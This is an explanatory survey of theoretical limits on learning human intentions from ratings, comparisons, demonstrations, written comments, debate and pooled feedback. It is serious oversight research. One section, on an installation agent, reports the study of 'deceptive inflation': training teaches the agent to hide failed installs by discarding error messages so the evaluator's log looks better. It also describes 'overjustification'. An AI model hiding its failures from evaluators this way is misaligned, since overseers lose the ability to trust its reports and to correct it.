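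In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) work out what a learner can guarantee after any set of demonstrations. Only the ratios between weights affect a person's choices, so they treat an intention as a direction and measure the distance between two intentions by the angle between them. The Chebyshev centre is the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains the feasible set. The angle $\alpha$ between the axis and the side of this cone measures the learner's remaining uncertainty. If the weights have length 1 and the available actions are at most 1 apart, a learner that acts on the centre has a worst-case regret of at most $\sin\alpha$ in its next decision, or 1 if $\alpha$ is 90° or more. For every angle, there are feasible sets on which no learner can guarantee a smaller regret.

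Take two features, speed and thoroughness, and a person who dislikes neither. The direction of their weights lies between 0°, where only speed matters, and 90°, where only thoroughness does. Before any demonstration $\alpha$ is 45°, and the worst-case regret is 0.71. The person then chooses among three actions:

| Action | Speed | Thoroughness | Best for directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.6 | 0 | below 33.7° |
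| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.3 | from 33.7° to 53.1° |
| Thorough | 0 | 0.6 | above 53.1° |

If they choose the balanced action, the centre of the feasible set is at 43.4° and $\alpha$ falls to 9.7°, so the worst-case regret is 0.17. Suppose the next decision is between two actions, one of which scores 0.69 more for speed and 0.73 less for thoroughness. The two actions tie at the centre. If the true direction is 53.1°, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, choosing the faster action loses $0.8 \times 0.73 - 0.6 \times 0.69 = 0.17$. If the true direction is 33.7°, choosing the slower one loses the same amount. These two directions are the ends of the feasible set and form an indistinguishable pair, so either choice could lose 0.17.

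It was lucky that the person chose the balanced action. If they had chosen the thorough one, the worst-case regret would still have been 0.32, so asking for this demonstration only guarantees a regret of at most 0.32. That is only a little better than the 0.38 guaranteed by comparing just the quick and thorough actions.

### Corrections after each decision

The learner often cannot choose which situations it sees demonstrated. Besbes and colleagues describe a medical system that recommends a treatment and later finds out what a senior doctor would have done, but never observes how well a treatment worked. The system's regret adds up over $T$ decisions, and the situations may arrive in the least favourable order.

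Besbes and colleagues prove that a learner that always acts on the current centre can lose a fixed amount in every round. With three features, the feasible directions form a patch on a sphere. Suppose the patch is shaped like half a disc. The smallest circle around it is the edge of the full disc, so the centre lies on the straight side of the patch. Now suppose that one action is better for every direction in the patch except those in a thin strip along that side. The learner acts on the centre, which is in the strip, and chooses wrongly. The expert's correction removes only the strip, and the centre of what remains is again on the straight side. If the disc extends 45° from its centre and the true intention is far from the straight side, the learner loses about 0.7 in each such round.

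They solve this by enclosing the feasible set in a slightly larger elliptical cone and acting on the cone's centre, which lies well inside it. A mistake with a large loss then always lets the learner discard a substantial part of the cone. The algorithm ignores corrections when its possible loss was small, because updating on them could make the cone long and thin. With $d$ features and $T$ decisions, its total regret grows at most in proportion to $d^4 \ln T$, whereas the best earlier bound grew as $\sqrt{T}$. Between a thousand and a million decisions, $\ln T$ doubles while $\sqrt{T}$ grows about 32-fold.

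More recent algorithms keep total regret below a limit that does not depend on $T$. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit proportional to $d$, using little computation per decision. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowers this to order $\sqrt{d}$ for a learner that makes some random choices.

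No learner can improve on $\sqrt{d}$ by more than a constant factor. The proof adapts a construction from *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025). Suppose each of the $d$ weights is $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, with the sign chosen at random, and each of the first $d$ decisions is between two actions that differ by 2 in one new feature. Earlier corrections contain no information about that feature's weight, so the learner is wrong half the time on average, and each error adds $2/\sqrt{d}$ to the regret. Over $d$ decisions the expected regret is $\sqrt{d}$, or 10 for 100 features.

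The constant in Sakaue's upper bound is $2^{21}$, so with ten features the bound gives no useful guarantee until the learner has made more than three million decisions. It is also unknown whether any algorithm can achieve the $\sqrt{d}$ rate in polynomial time. For now, the algorithm with regret proportional to $d$ is more practical.

A limit on total regret means that the average regret per decision tends to zero, but it does not determine when the remaining mistakes will happen. A feature that has not mattered in any situation so far can cause a large loss years later. Some different intentions also never lead to different demonstrations.

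These results also assume that the learner knows which features matter, and most of them assume that the expert always chooses the best action. If a person whose true direction is 30° picks the balanced action by mistake, the learner rules out the true direction. According to Sakaue, however, the bound of Cai and colleagues covers any expert whose action is at least as good as the learner's, with regret measured against the expert's action. People would therefore only have to match or improve on the assistant's choice, which is usually easier than finding the best one.

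### Explanations in words

A written comment can identify a mistake and a way to correct it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that acts repeatedly and receives only text, never the reward. The learner considers *hypotheses* about what is intended, each of which determines the reward of every action. A *verifier* scores how badly a hypothesis fits a comment, with 0 meaning that the two are consistent.

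Their measure of difficulty is the *transfer eluder dimension*. Let $\Delta_a(\eta, \eta')$ be the average extra penalty that hypothesis $\eta$ receives, compared with the best-fitting hypothesis, for comments on action $a$ when $\eta'$ is true. An action $a$ depends on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at accuracy $\varepsilon$ if, for every pair of hypotheses,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_{a_i}(\eta, \eta') \le \varepsilon^2 \quad \text{implies} \quad |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \varepsilon,$$

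where $r_\eta(a)$ is the reward of $a$ under $\eta$. In other words, hypotheses that the earlier comments could not separate must nearly agree about the new action. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on those before it, at $\varepsilon$ or some coarser accuracy. It is small if a few comments are enough to settle the rewards of all other actions.

Xu and colleagues calculate how this dimension grows when the learner must find a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options per step. The last column below shows the largest number of wrong attempts a careful learner could need for five steps with ten options each.

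| Feedback on an attempt | Growth of the dimension | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | $S^L$ | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $SL$ | 45 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

With the first kind of feedback, the learner can only check whether one exact guess is right, which was just as slow in the search among 1,000 goals. Once the learner knows where the first mistake is, it can solve one step at a time, with at most nine wrong guesses per step. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the same analysis to written critiques in language model training.

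This exponential gain is specific to one problem. The general theorem shows only that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards, in terms of these dimensions, if the verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses whose rewards differ. Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, which discards hypotheses that fit the comments poorly. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. Its regret after $T$ rounds grows at most as $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for standard methods that observe rewards. After 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100. With a more specific verifier, such as one based on squared errors, HELiX's rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$.

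The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to fit the comments at least as well, on average, as any other hypothesis does. Occasional mistakes in the comments are therefore harmless, but a consistent misdiagnosis can violate this condition. For example, if someone bothered by the tone of replies always complains about their length, a verifier that takes comments literally will favour "shorter is better", and further complaints will strengthen the error. The learner must also be able to work out the rewards each hypothesis implies.

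The transfer eluder dimension cannot serve as a lower bound on error. Xu and colleagues point out that it can be infinite even when the problem is solved in one step, because a comment can name the best action but reveal nothing about rewards. Counting the possible transcripts gives only a weak bound, since a 20-word comment from a vocabulary of 1,000 has $10^{60}$ possible forms. So there is no useful general lower bound for written explanations yet.

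### Judging long outputs in parts

People may be unable to judge a long output reliably as a whole. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) ask whether judging its parts is enough. Suppose an assistant writes essays of ten 100-word arguments for readers who can judge at most 100 words at a time. One part of the assistant chooses the arguments, and another writes them.

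If readers give numerical ratings, they need to judge only the separate arguments. The regrets from the parts add up instead of multiplying, and with a standard learning algorithm the total over $K$ essays grows as $\sqrt{K}$. The reward for each part must include a large bonus for ending where the outline requires, since a brilliant paragraph that goes off topic could spoil everything after it.

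Comparisons within parts are not sufficient, however many the learner collects. Suppose an essay can use either an economic or a historical argument, and readers compare only different versions of the same argument. Adding one point to the value of every historical version changes none of their comparisons, because the extra point cancels. The learner therefore receives the same answers whether the intended values make the historical argument a point better than the economic one or a point worse. Any fixed choice between the two arguments loses a point in one of these cases. Numerical ratings would reveal the difference.

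Yan and Lipton therefore add comparisons between whole outlines. With $N_l$ comparisons of parts and $N_h$ of outlines, the regret falls as $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ if readers know how well the assistant currently writes each argument. Readers may find it easier to imagine that every argument is written perfectly, but the first term then falls only as $N_l^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons of parts rather than four times as many.

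All these results measure regret against the best system that follows the same kind of outline, and they require every goal in an outline to be achievable. If the available outlines are poor, the learner can have almost no regret and still write poor essays.

### How much of a debate a judge must read

Some outputs can't be judged part by part because nobody knows which part matters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about an answer until they disagree about a single step simple enough for a person to check. The person's verdict may be more reliable than their unaided judgement, but it is still a yes or a no. There are at most $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ verdicts, so the counting floor on error in learning the person's intention still applies.

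*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits the judge has to read to reach one correct verdict. Suppose the answer comes from a computation with $s$ steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into one. The first debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The second, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then reads three more bits to check its result against its two inputs. The total is $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 for a million steps.

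The judge cannot manage with many fewer bits. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can read fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. If the right answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, and so needs to read at least 20 bits. Choosing at random what to read saves at most about three bits if the judge may be wrong a third of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long.

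These figures assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the one defending the right answer plays perfectly. They also concern functions that the debaters and the judge already know, such as the correct output of a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the separate problem of how many questions about human values a debate would need.

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which Alice claims that the product of two huge primes is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can quickly confirm that the number is not prime, but he can't show which of her claims is false without finding a factor, which is infeasible.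 In their protocol, Bob instead assigns probabilities to Alice's claims, and Alice has to show where they are wrong. An honest Alice can win only if she knows whether her subclaims are true and her conclusion is not too sensitive to any small number of them.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) turn this last condition into an exact count of human judgements. Suppose that a claim is true if a majority of 61 published studies agree with it, and Alice lists 40 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 30 studies agree with it, so at least ten of her 40 are wrong. Bob can check one of the 40 at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of finding a wrong one. If Alice had listed only 31 studies, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 31 to find it. The protocol makes her lose if she relies on such a fragile argument.

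The *fractional block sensitivity*, $\rho$, measures fragility. It is 4 in the example with 40 studies and 31 in the example with 31. For a claim that needs all $q$ of its supporting claims to be true, it is $q$. Each study Bob picks may rest on further claims, so the debate continues through $d$ levels until a person judges one simple claim. One run catches a false answer with a probability of at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three levels and $\rho = 4$, this bound is 1/64, so 191 runs, each ending in one human judgement, have at least a 95% chance of catching a false answer. Checking everything could take $61^3$, or about 227,000, judgements.

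Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every level has a sensitivity of at least 4, any method that checks the argument correctly 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements, even if Bob is honest. The proof assumes that the debaters can query human judgement but not analyse it, and that the simple claims at the bottom are all different. Since 58 is about a third of 191, better debate rules alone could reduce the number of judgements here by at most a factor of about three. A larger reduction would require less fragile arguments or some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

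### Kinds of feedback compared

The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors except where the table gives exact numbers. They show how each method scales, but they measure different things and so cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Feedback | What one answer rules out | Best known rate | Assumption behind the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rating | Intentions that give the behaviour any other score | Error of $1/(2n)$ for one setting; $d$ ratings determine $d$ feature weights | A slope limit, or known features |
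| Comparison | Intentions that prefer the other behaviour | Error falls as $1/n$ with fixed pairs and exponentially with adaptive ones | Correct answers and freely chosen pairs |
| Demonstration | Intentions under which another available action would have been better | Total regret of order $\sqrt{d}$ over any number of decisions | Known features and an expert who always chooses the best action |
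| Written comment | Hypotheses that the comment contradicts | Regret of order $T^{3/4}$ in general; $L$ wrong attempts if each comment corrects the first of $L$ steps | Comments that are not systematically misleading, and a learner that can interpret them |
| Ratings of parts | Intentions that give the part any other score | Regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ tasks | A good outline with achievable goals |
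| Comparisons of parts and outlines | Intentions that make the observed choice unlikely | Regret of order $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ | Judges who know how well the system currently carries out each part |
| Debate about a known computation | One of the two possible verdicts | $\log_2 s + 3$ bits read for $s$ steps | Debaters with unlimited computing power, one of them honest |
| Debate that ends in a human judgement | A false claim, if the judgement exposes it | Order $\rho^d$ judgements for $d$ levels | Arguments with a sensitivity of at most $\rho$, and an honest debater who can answer every subclaim |

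## Errors that no number of questions removes

With exact ratings of one setting, the error floor is $1/(2n)$, so a team can make the error as small as it likes by collecting enough ratings. But suppose people can only rate settings up to 0.5, because nobody has yet used an assistant that acts more freely. Even if they rated all of those settings, the score at setting 1 could still be up to 0.5 above or below the score at setting 0.5. The *unlimited-budget floor* is the smallest worst-case error that remains when the learner has an answer to every permitted question.

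This floor is above zero if an indistinguishable pair of intentions would lead to the same answer to every permitted question. In the example, one intention scores 0 up to setting 0.5 and then rises at the maximum permitted slope, and the other is its negative. They are 1 apart at setting 1, so the floor is at least 0.5. If people's answers are partly random, each possible answer must have the same probability under both intentions. If answers may contain errors in any direction, the same answers need only be possible under both intentions.

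Finding no such pair is only mildly reassuring. For example, if a score is known only to be continuous and bounded, rating every setting would determine it completely, but no finite number of ratings reduces the worst-case error.

### Goals that the feedback cannot separate

Two intentions can give the same answers and still lead to the same behaviour, in which case the ambiguity between them does no harm. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Let $D(R)$ be everything that a kind of feedback would reveal about the reward function $R$ with unlimited data, and let $U(R)$ be what the learner wants to compute from it, such as the best behaviour. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

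$$D(R_1) = D(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad U(R_1) = U(R_2).$$

Suppose an assistant drafts a report and then finishes it, and a reward that comes one step later is multiplied by 0.9. One reward function gives nothing for the draft and 10 for finishing, for a total of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Another gives 4.5 for the draft and 5 for finishing, which also totals $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$. If the second function also deducts 5 when the assistant abandons a draft, the total in that case is $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$, the same as under the first.

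This is an example of *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state $s$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.9 here). Over a complete course of action, the added terms all cancel except the one for the starting state. Comparing complete courses of action from the same start therefore cannot reveal the change, and the best behaviour stays the same.

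Exact comparisons can also leave a more serious ambiguity. Suppose a person prefers a full report to an outline, and an outline to nothing. The three outcomes could be worth 1, 0.9 and 0, or 1, 0.1 and 0, and the person would answer every comparison the same way. The assistant must choose between writing an outline and attempting a full report, which has a 50% chance of ending with nothing. The attempt is worth 0.5 on average, which is 0.4 less than the outline if the outline is worth 0.9, and 0.4 more if it is worth 0.1. Either choice could therefore lose 0.4 on average, however many comparisons of outcomes the assistant collects.

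Asking people to compare the outline with the gamble itself would resolve this. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between gambles determine the reward function up to potential shaping, a change of scale, and the rewards for events that can never happen. None of these changes which behaviour is best in the same environment.

Noisy comparisons can also help. A common model of human choice, named after Boltzmann or after Bradley and Terry, says that a person prefers an option worth $g$ more than the alternative with probability

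$$\sigma(\beta g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta g}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, people would choose the report over the outline 71% of the time if the outline is worth 0.1 and 52% of the time if it is worth 0.9. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals how strong the preference is, which error-free comparisons do not. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise. People whose mistakes follow some other pattern could mislead a learner that assumes this formula.

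Demonstrations leave more ambiguity than most other kinds of feedback. Most of it is harmless as long as the system acts in the environment where people gave the demonstrations, but it can matter a great deal in a new one. Suppose that skipping a check saves an hour half the time and causes an error half the time. Whether a sensible person skips it depends only on the average of the two rewards, so demonstrations cannot distinguish rewards of 2 for the saved hour and −2 for the error from the reverse. In an office where skipping the check causes an error nine times out of ten, the average would be −1.6 under the first pair of rewards and 1.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, demonstrations may place no constraint on the value of actions whose consequences have changed.

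Demonstrations from several environments would lower this minimum error, and so would comparisons in which people see the outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot. In the earlier essay example, comparisons between outlines supplied information that comparisons within arguments did not.

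### Telling goals from mistakes

These results assume that the learner knows how people's goals lead to their answers or actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study what happens without this knowledge in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the behaviour $p(R)$. Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, because for each behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

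One pair of indistinguishable explanations is especially troublesome. Someone who always keeps backups may be acting sensibly because they want to keep their files, or they may want to lose their files but consistently do the opposite of what would achieve this. In general, the reward function $-R$ with a planner that gets everything backwards produces exactly the same behaviour as $R$ with the original planner.

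Suppose a system cannot tell $R$ from $-R$. Under $R$, its loss is the best achievable value minus the value it obtains. Under $-R$, its loss is the value it obtains minus the worst achievable value. The two losses add up to the gap between the best and worst values, so at least one of them is at least half that gap, whatever the system does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out the backwards one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing a planner and a reward function takes only a short extra instruction, so the backwards explanation is at most slightly more complex than the true one. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the true one, for example that the person has no goals and just happens to behave this way. That explanation needs little more than a description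 of the behaviour, whereas an accurate one must also describe the person's biases. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the conclusion is false.

More observation cannot lower this floor, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner can predict the person's behaviour perfectly. The learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Observation cannot supply these. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. For example, a team could let people mark some of their own choices as mistakes and assume these reports are usually right. Every floor in the earlier sections depends on a similar assumption, which is built into the information map.

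### Facts the evaluator cannot see

Even people who have clear goals and answer carefully may not see what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while a human evaluator sees only the log. The agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards all error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

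Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −8 and no attempt 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, and so values the log at $0.1 \times (-8) = -0.8$.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
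| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.8 |
| Installs it and logs errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 1 | 4.6 |

Standard training treats the evaluator's rating of the log as a rating of what happened, so the agent learns to hide errors. It would learn to log them only if the evaluator's suspicion rose above 62.5%, because the evaluator would then rate a silent log below one that shows an error. In their version of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent's behaviour changed exactly at the predicted level of suspicion.

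Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The opposite failure, *overjustification*, occurs when an agent performs worse at its task to avoid looking worse than it is. For instance, it might fill the log with details the evaluator doesn't want because a short log would arouse suspicion. They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and no truly optimal behaviour also looks best, then standard training with unlimited comparisons leads to at least one of the two failures.

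Part of this error comes from a poor algorithm rather than missing information. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs could take them into account. But it would still have some worst-case error however many questions it asked, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. The learner cannot tell whether both are worth 10, or a success with normal logging is worth 0 and one with errors discarded is worth 20. In the latter case, discarding errors would be the best choice, with an average value of 6 against −2.5 for logging them.

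In general, let $G$ be the true value of each possible course of events, and let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix that averages these values according to the evaluator's beliefs about each observation. Adding $G'$ to $G$ leaves all feedback unchanged if

$$\mathbf{B}\,G' = 0.$$

In the example, $G'$ is −10 for a success with normal logging and +10 for a success with errors discarded. The additions that satisfy this equation and correspond to some reward function form what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. Unlike potential shaping, the ambiguity can change which behaviour is best. If the values are unbounded, it can also make the worst-case loss arbitrarily large. In four simulated tests, standard training never found the best behaviour, while a learner with the correct belief model found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute that learner's one failure to the ambiguity and one of its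 three successes to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a condition under which a learner that models the evaluator's beliefs can recover the true value of every behaviour. They assume that a behaviour's value to the evaluator is a weighted sum of its features, but that the evaluator judges it by the features they believe it has. The condition is that each behaviour's true feature list is a weighted sum of the feature lists the evaluator believed they saw. This condition is also necessary if the learner has no prior knowledge of the weights the evaluator gives to features.

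In one example, an evaluator scores blocks of code. The features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, in that order. The evaluator sees four blocks and believes their features are (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The last block actually has a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. Because the first entry is 0 in all four lists, the feedback contains no information about the weight of vulnerabilities, and a learner could conclude that people like vulnerabilities.

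One more block, in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator gives the last of the original blocks a score of 3 and the new one, with features (1, 0, 0, 1), a score of −7. Validity then has a weight of 3 and vulnerabilities a weight of −10. The learner can also correct the evaluator's earlier mistake, since the block that received a 3 should have received −7.

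To do this, the learner has to know both what was in the code and what the evaluator believed was in it, which is a demanding requirement. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the learned values. Lang and Forré also show that the learner can use a different belief model, provided this model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

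A team can lower this floor only by changing what evaluators can see. For each feature that matters, there must be some cases in which evaluators notice it, but they don't need to see everything in every case. In the installation example, showing the agent's command together with the log for some of the successful installations would let the evaluator value the two kinds of success separately.

### Answers that are always slightly wrong

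Errors that can all point in the same direction do not average out as independent random errors do. Filmus, Moran and Nesterova (2026), in *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries*, calculate exactly how much error then remains. A learner wants to locate an unknown point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space. It chooses any direction $v$ of length 1, and an adversary reports the position of $x$ along that direction with an error of at most $\delta$. With unlimited questions, the smallest worst-case distance between the estimate and $x$ is

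$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{d+1}}\;\delta.$$

This geometric theorem applies to human ratings if $x$ is a list of $d$ feature weights and each question asks for the score of a behaviour with features $v$. The limit is $1.15\delta$ for two features and $1.35\delta$ for ten, and approaches $1.41\delta$ as the number of features grows.

For two features, the adversary can guarantee this error with an equilateral triangle whose sides are $2\delta$ long. In any direction, the positions of the three corners span at most $2\delta$. The adversary reports the midpoint of that span, which is within $\delta$ of each corner's position, so every corner remains a possible value of $x$ however many questions the learner asks. The best estimate is the centre of the triangle, which is about $1.15\delta$ from each corner. For $d$ features, the adversary uses a regular simplex, a shape with $d + 1$ corners that are all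 the same distance apart.

The adversary cannot force a larger error than this. Once the learner has asked about every direction, any two points that still fit all the answers are at most $2\delta$ apart, because one of those directions runs along the line between them and both points must be within $\delta$ of the answer for it. Jung's theorem, from 1901, says that a set of diameter $D$ in $d$ dimensions fits in a ball of radius $D\sqrt{d/(2(d+1))}$, which gives the same limit when $D = 2\delta$. An argument using only two indistinguishable points would have proved a lower bound of only $\delta$, because the smallest ball containing a triangle or simplex can have a radius greater than half the shape's diameter.

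When the number of features $d$ is fixed, an adaptive learner can approach the limit very quickly. Once it has asked about enough directions, any points that still force an error above the limit must lie close to the corners of a single simplex. The learner then asks about the directions of the simplex's edges, which takes $d(d+1)/2$ questions, or three for two features. Each round of these questions roughly squares the excess error (the amount above the limit), apart from constants that depend on $d$. With a constant of 1, an excess of 0.01 would fall to 0.0001 after one round and to 0.00000001 after two.

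The initial stage requires many questions when there are many features. Filmus and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow exponentially with $d$ to bring the error close to its limit. In their proof of the lower bound, the adversary answers 0 to every question, and a calculation with random points shows that two distant points almost certainly fit all the answers. With the constants from this proof, the worst-case error for 1,000 features is at least about $4.2\delta$ after 1,000 questions and $3.0\delta$ after a million, compared with a limit of $1.41\delta$.

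A learner that only has to predict the ratings, without finding a single list of weights behind them, has a lower limit of exactly $\delta$, as in Foucart's result for one setting. But its predictions may not fit any list of weights, and the method Filmus and colleagues use has to store every question and answer.

The floor is proportional to $\delta$, so halving the largest rating error halves it. Clearer rating scales or more time per question might achieve this. Asking about exaggerated examples might also lower the floor. Filmus and colleagues rule out the mathematical equivalent by fixing the length of $v$, because a learner could otherwise ask about very long vectors, for which an error of $\delta$ would hardly matter. If people's errors stayed the same size for behaviours whose features were ten times as strong, the floor would be ten times lower, but people may well judge extreme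 examples less accurately. Using several raters or different wordings would also help, but only if their errors were independent enough to average out.

### Sources that share a bias

Several sources may also be wrong in the same way. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that makes $K$ decisions. After each decision, each of $M$ sources compares the system's behaviour with that of a fixed reference system. Each source's probability of preferring the system's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's by a total of at most $\omega$ over all $K$ decisions. The sources may spread this deviation evenly or concentrate it in a few cases that the learner cannot identify. Regret is the total shortfall in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the system, compared with the best possible behaviour.

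Ignoring logarithmic factors and the cost of learning how the environment works, the algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\max\{\sqrt{K/M},\, \omega\}$. Increasing the number of sources, $M$, reduces the random part of the error, $\sqrt{K/M}$, but not the part due to bias, $\omega$.

Shi and colleagues prove that $\omega$ is unavoidable by comparing two possible worlds that differ in which of two actions is better. In each world, the ideal judge prefers the better action to the reference with probability $\tfrac12 + \omega/K$, where $K$ is the number of decisions, and the other action with probability $\tfrac12$. All sources answer as if by tossing a fair coin, so the feedback is the same in both worlds, and their total deviation stays within $\omega$. With $K = 10{,}000$ and $\omega = 500$, each wrong choice adds 0.05 to the regret.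 A learner that is wrong half the time has a regret of 250, and no learner can guarantee less in both worlds, however many sources it has.

Whether this sets a minimum error even with an unlimited budget depends on how $\omega$ grows. If the total bias stays at 500 as the number of decisions increases, the average regret per decision can fall to zero, but if the sources are off by 0.05 every time, the worst-case average regret stays at or above 0.025 per decision, however many decisions there are.

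A learner that treats biased answers as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues give an example in which the regret of a standard method grows as $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With 10,000 decisions, one source and $\omega = 10$, the regret is of order 1,000, compared with about 100 for their own algorithm, which gives less weight to the comparisons it is most uncertain about. But the team must supply an upper limit for $\omega$, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true bias is larger.

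Adding more sources with the same bias does not lower the minimum worst-case error. To lower it, a team would need feedback that differs between the two worlds. Even a modest number of judgements by more careful evaluators could provide this, if those evaluators don't share the bias.

### People who disagree

Pooling can lose information even when nobody is biased. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population in which people value the same outputs differently and each person makes a single comparison. The learner tries to maximise the average value, or utility, across the population. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method obtains, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

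They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. When there are many possible outputs, no method can then guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with comparisons from infinitely many people. If people choose the best possible output over the worst 99% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. The best guarantee is then less than half of the achievable average utility.

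The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose 19% of people give one special output a utility of 1 and every other output 0. The remaining 81% give the special output 0 and every other output 0.1. When the special output appears in a comparison, almost everyone in the minority chooses it. People in the majority slightly prefer the alternative and choose the special output about 39% of the time, so its overall win rate is 50%. Every other pair of outputs also splits evenly, since nobody has a preference between them.

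The learner therefore sees only even splits and cannot tell which output is special, even though that output has an average utility of about 0.19 and the others have 0.08, a ratio of 2.3. The comparisons don't reveal this difference because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts the choice probability only about four times as far from one half.

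Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix beats on average, matches this lower bound exactly, but standard training on a single reward function does worse. For $\beta = 4.6$, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of about 5.5 on the distortion of standard training, but only when there is no limit on how far the system can move from its original behaviour. Developers normally limit that movement, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. A better algorithm could reduce the distortion to 2.34, but no lower.

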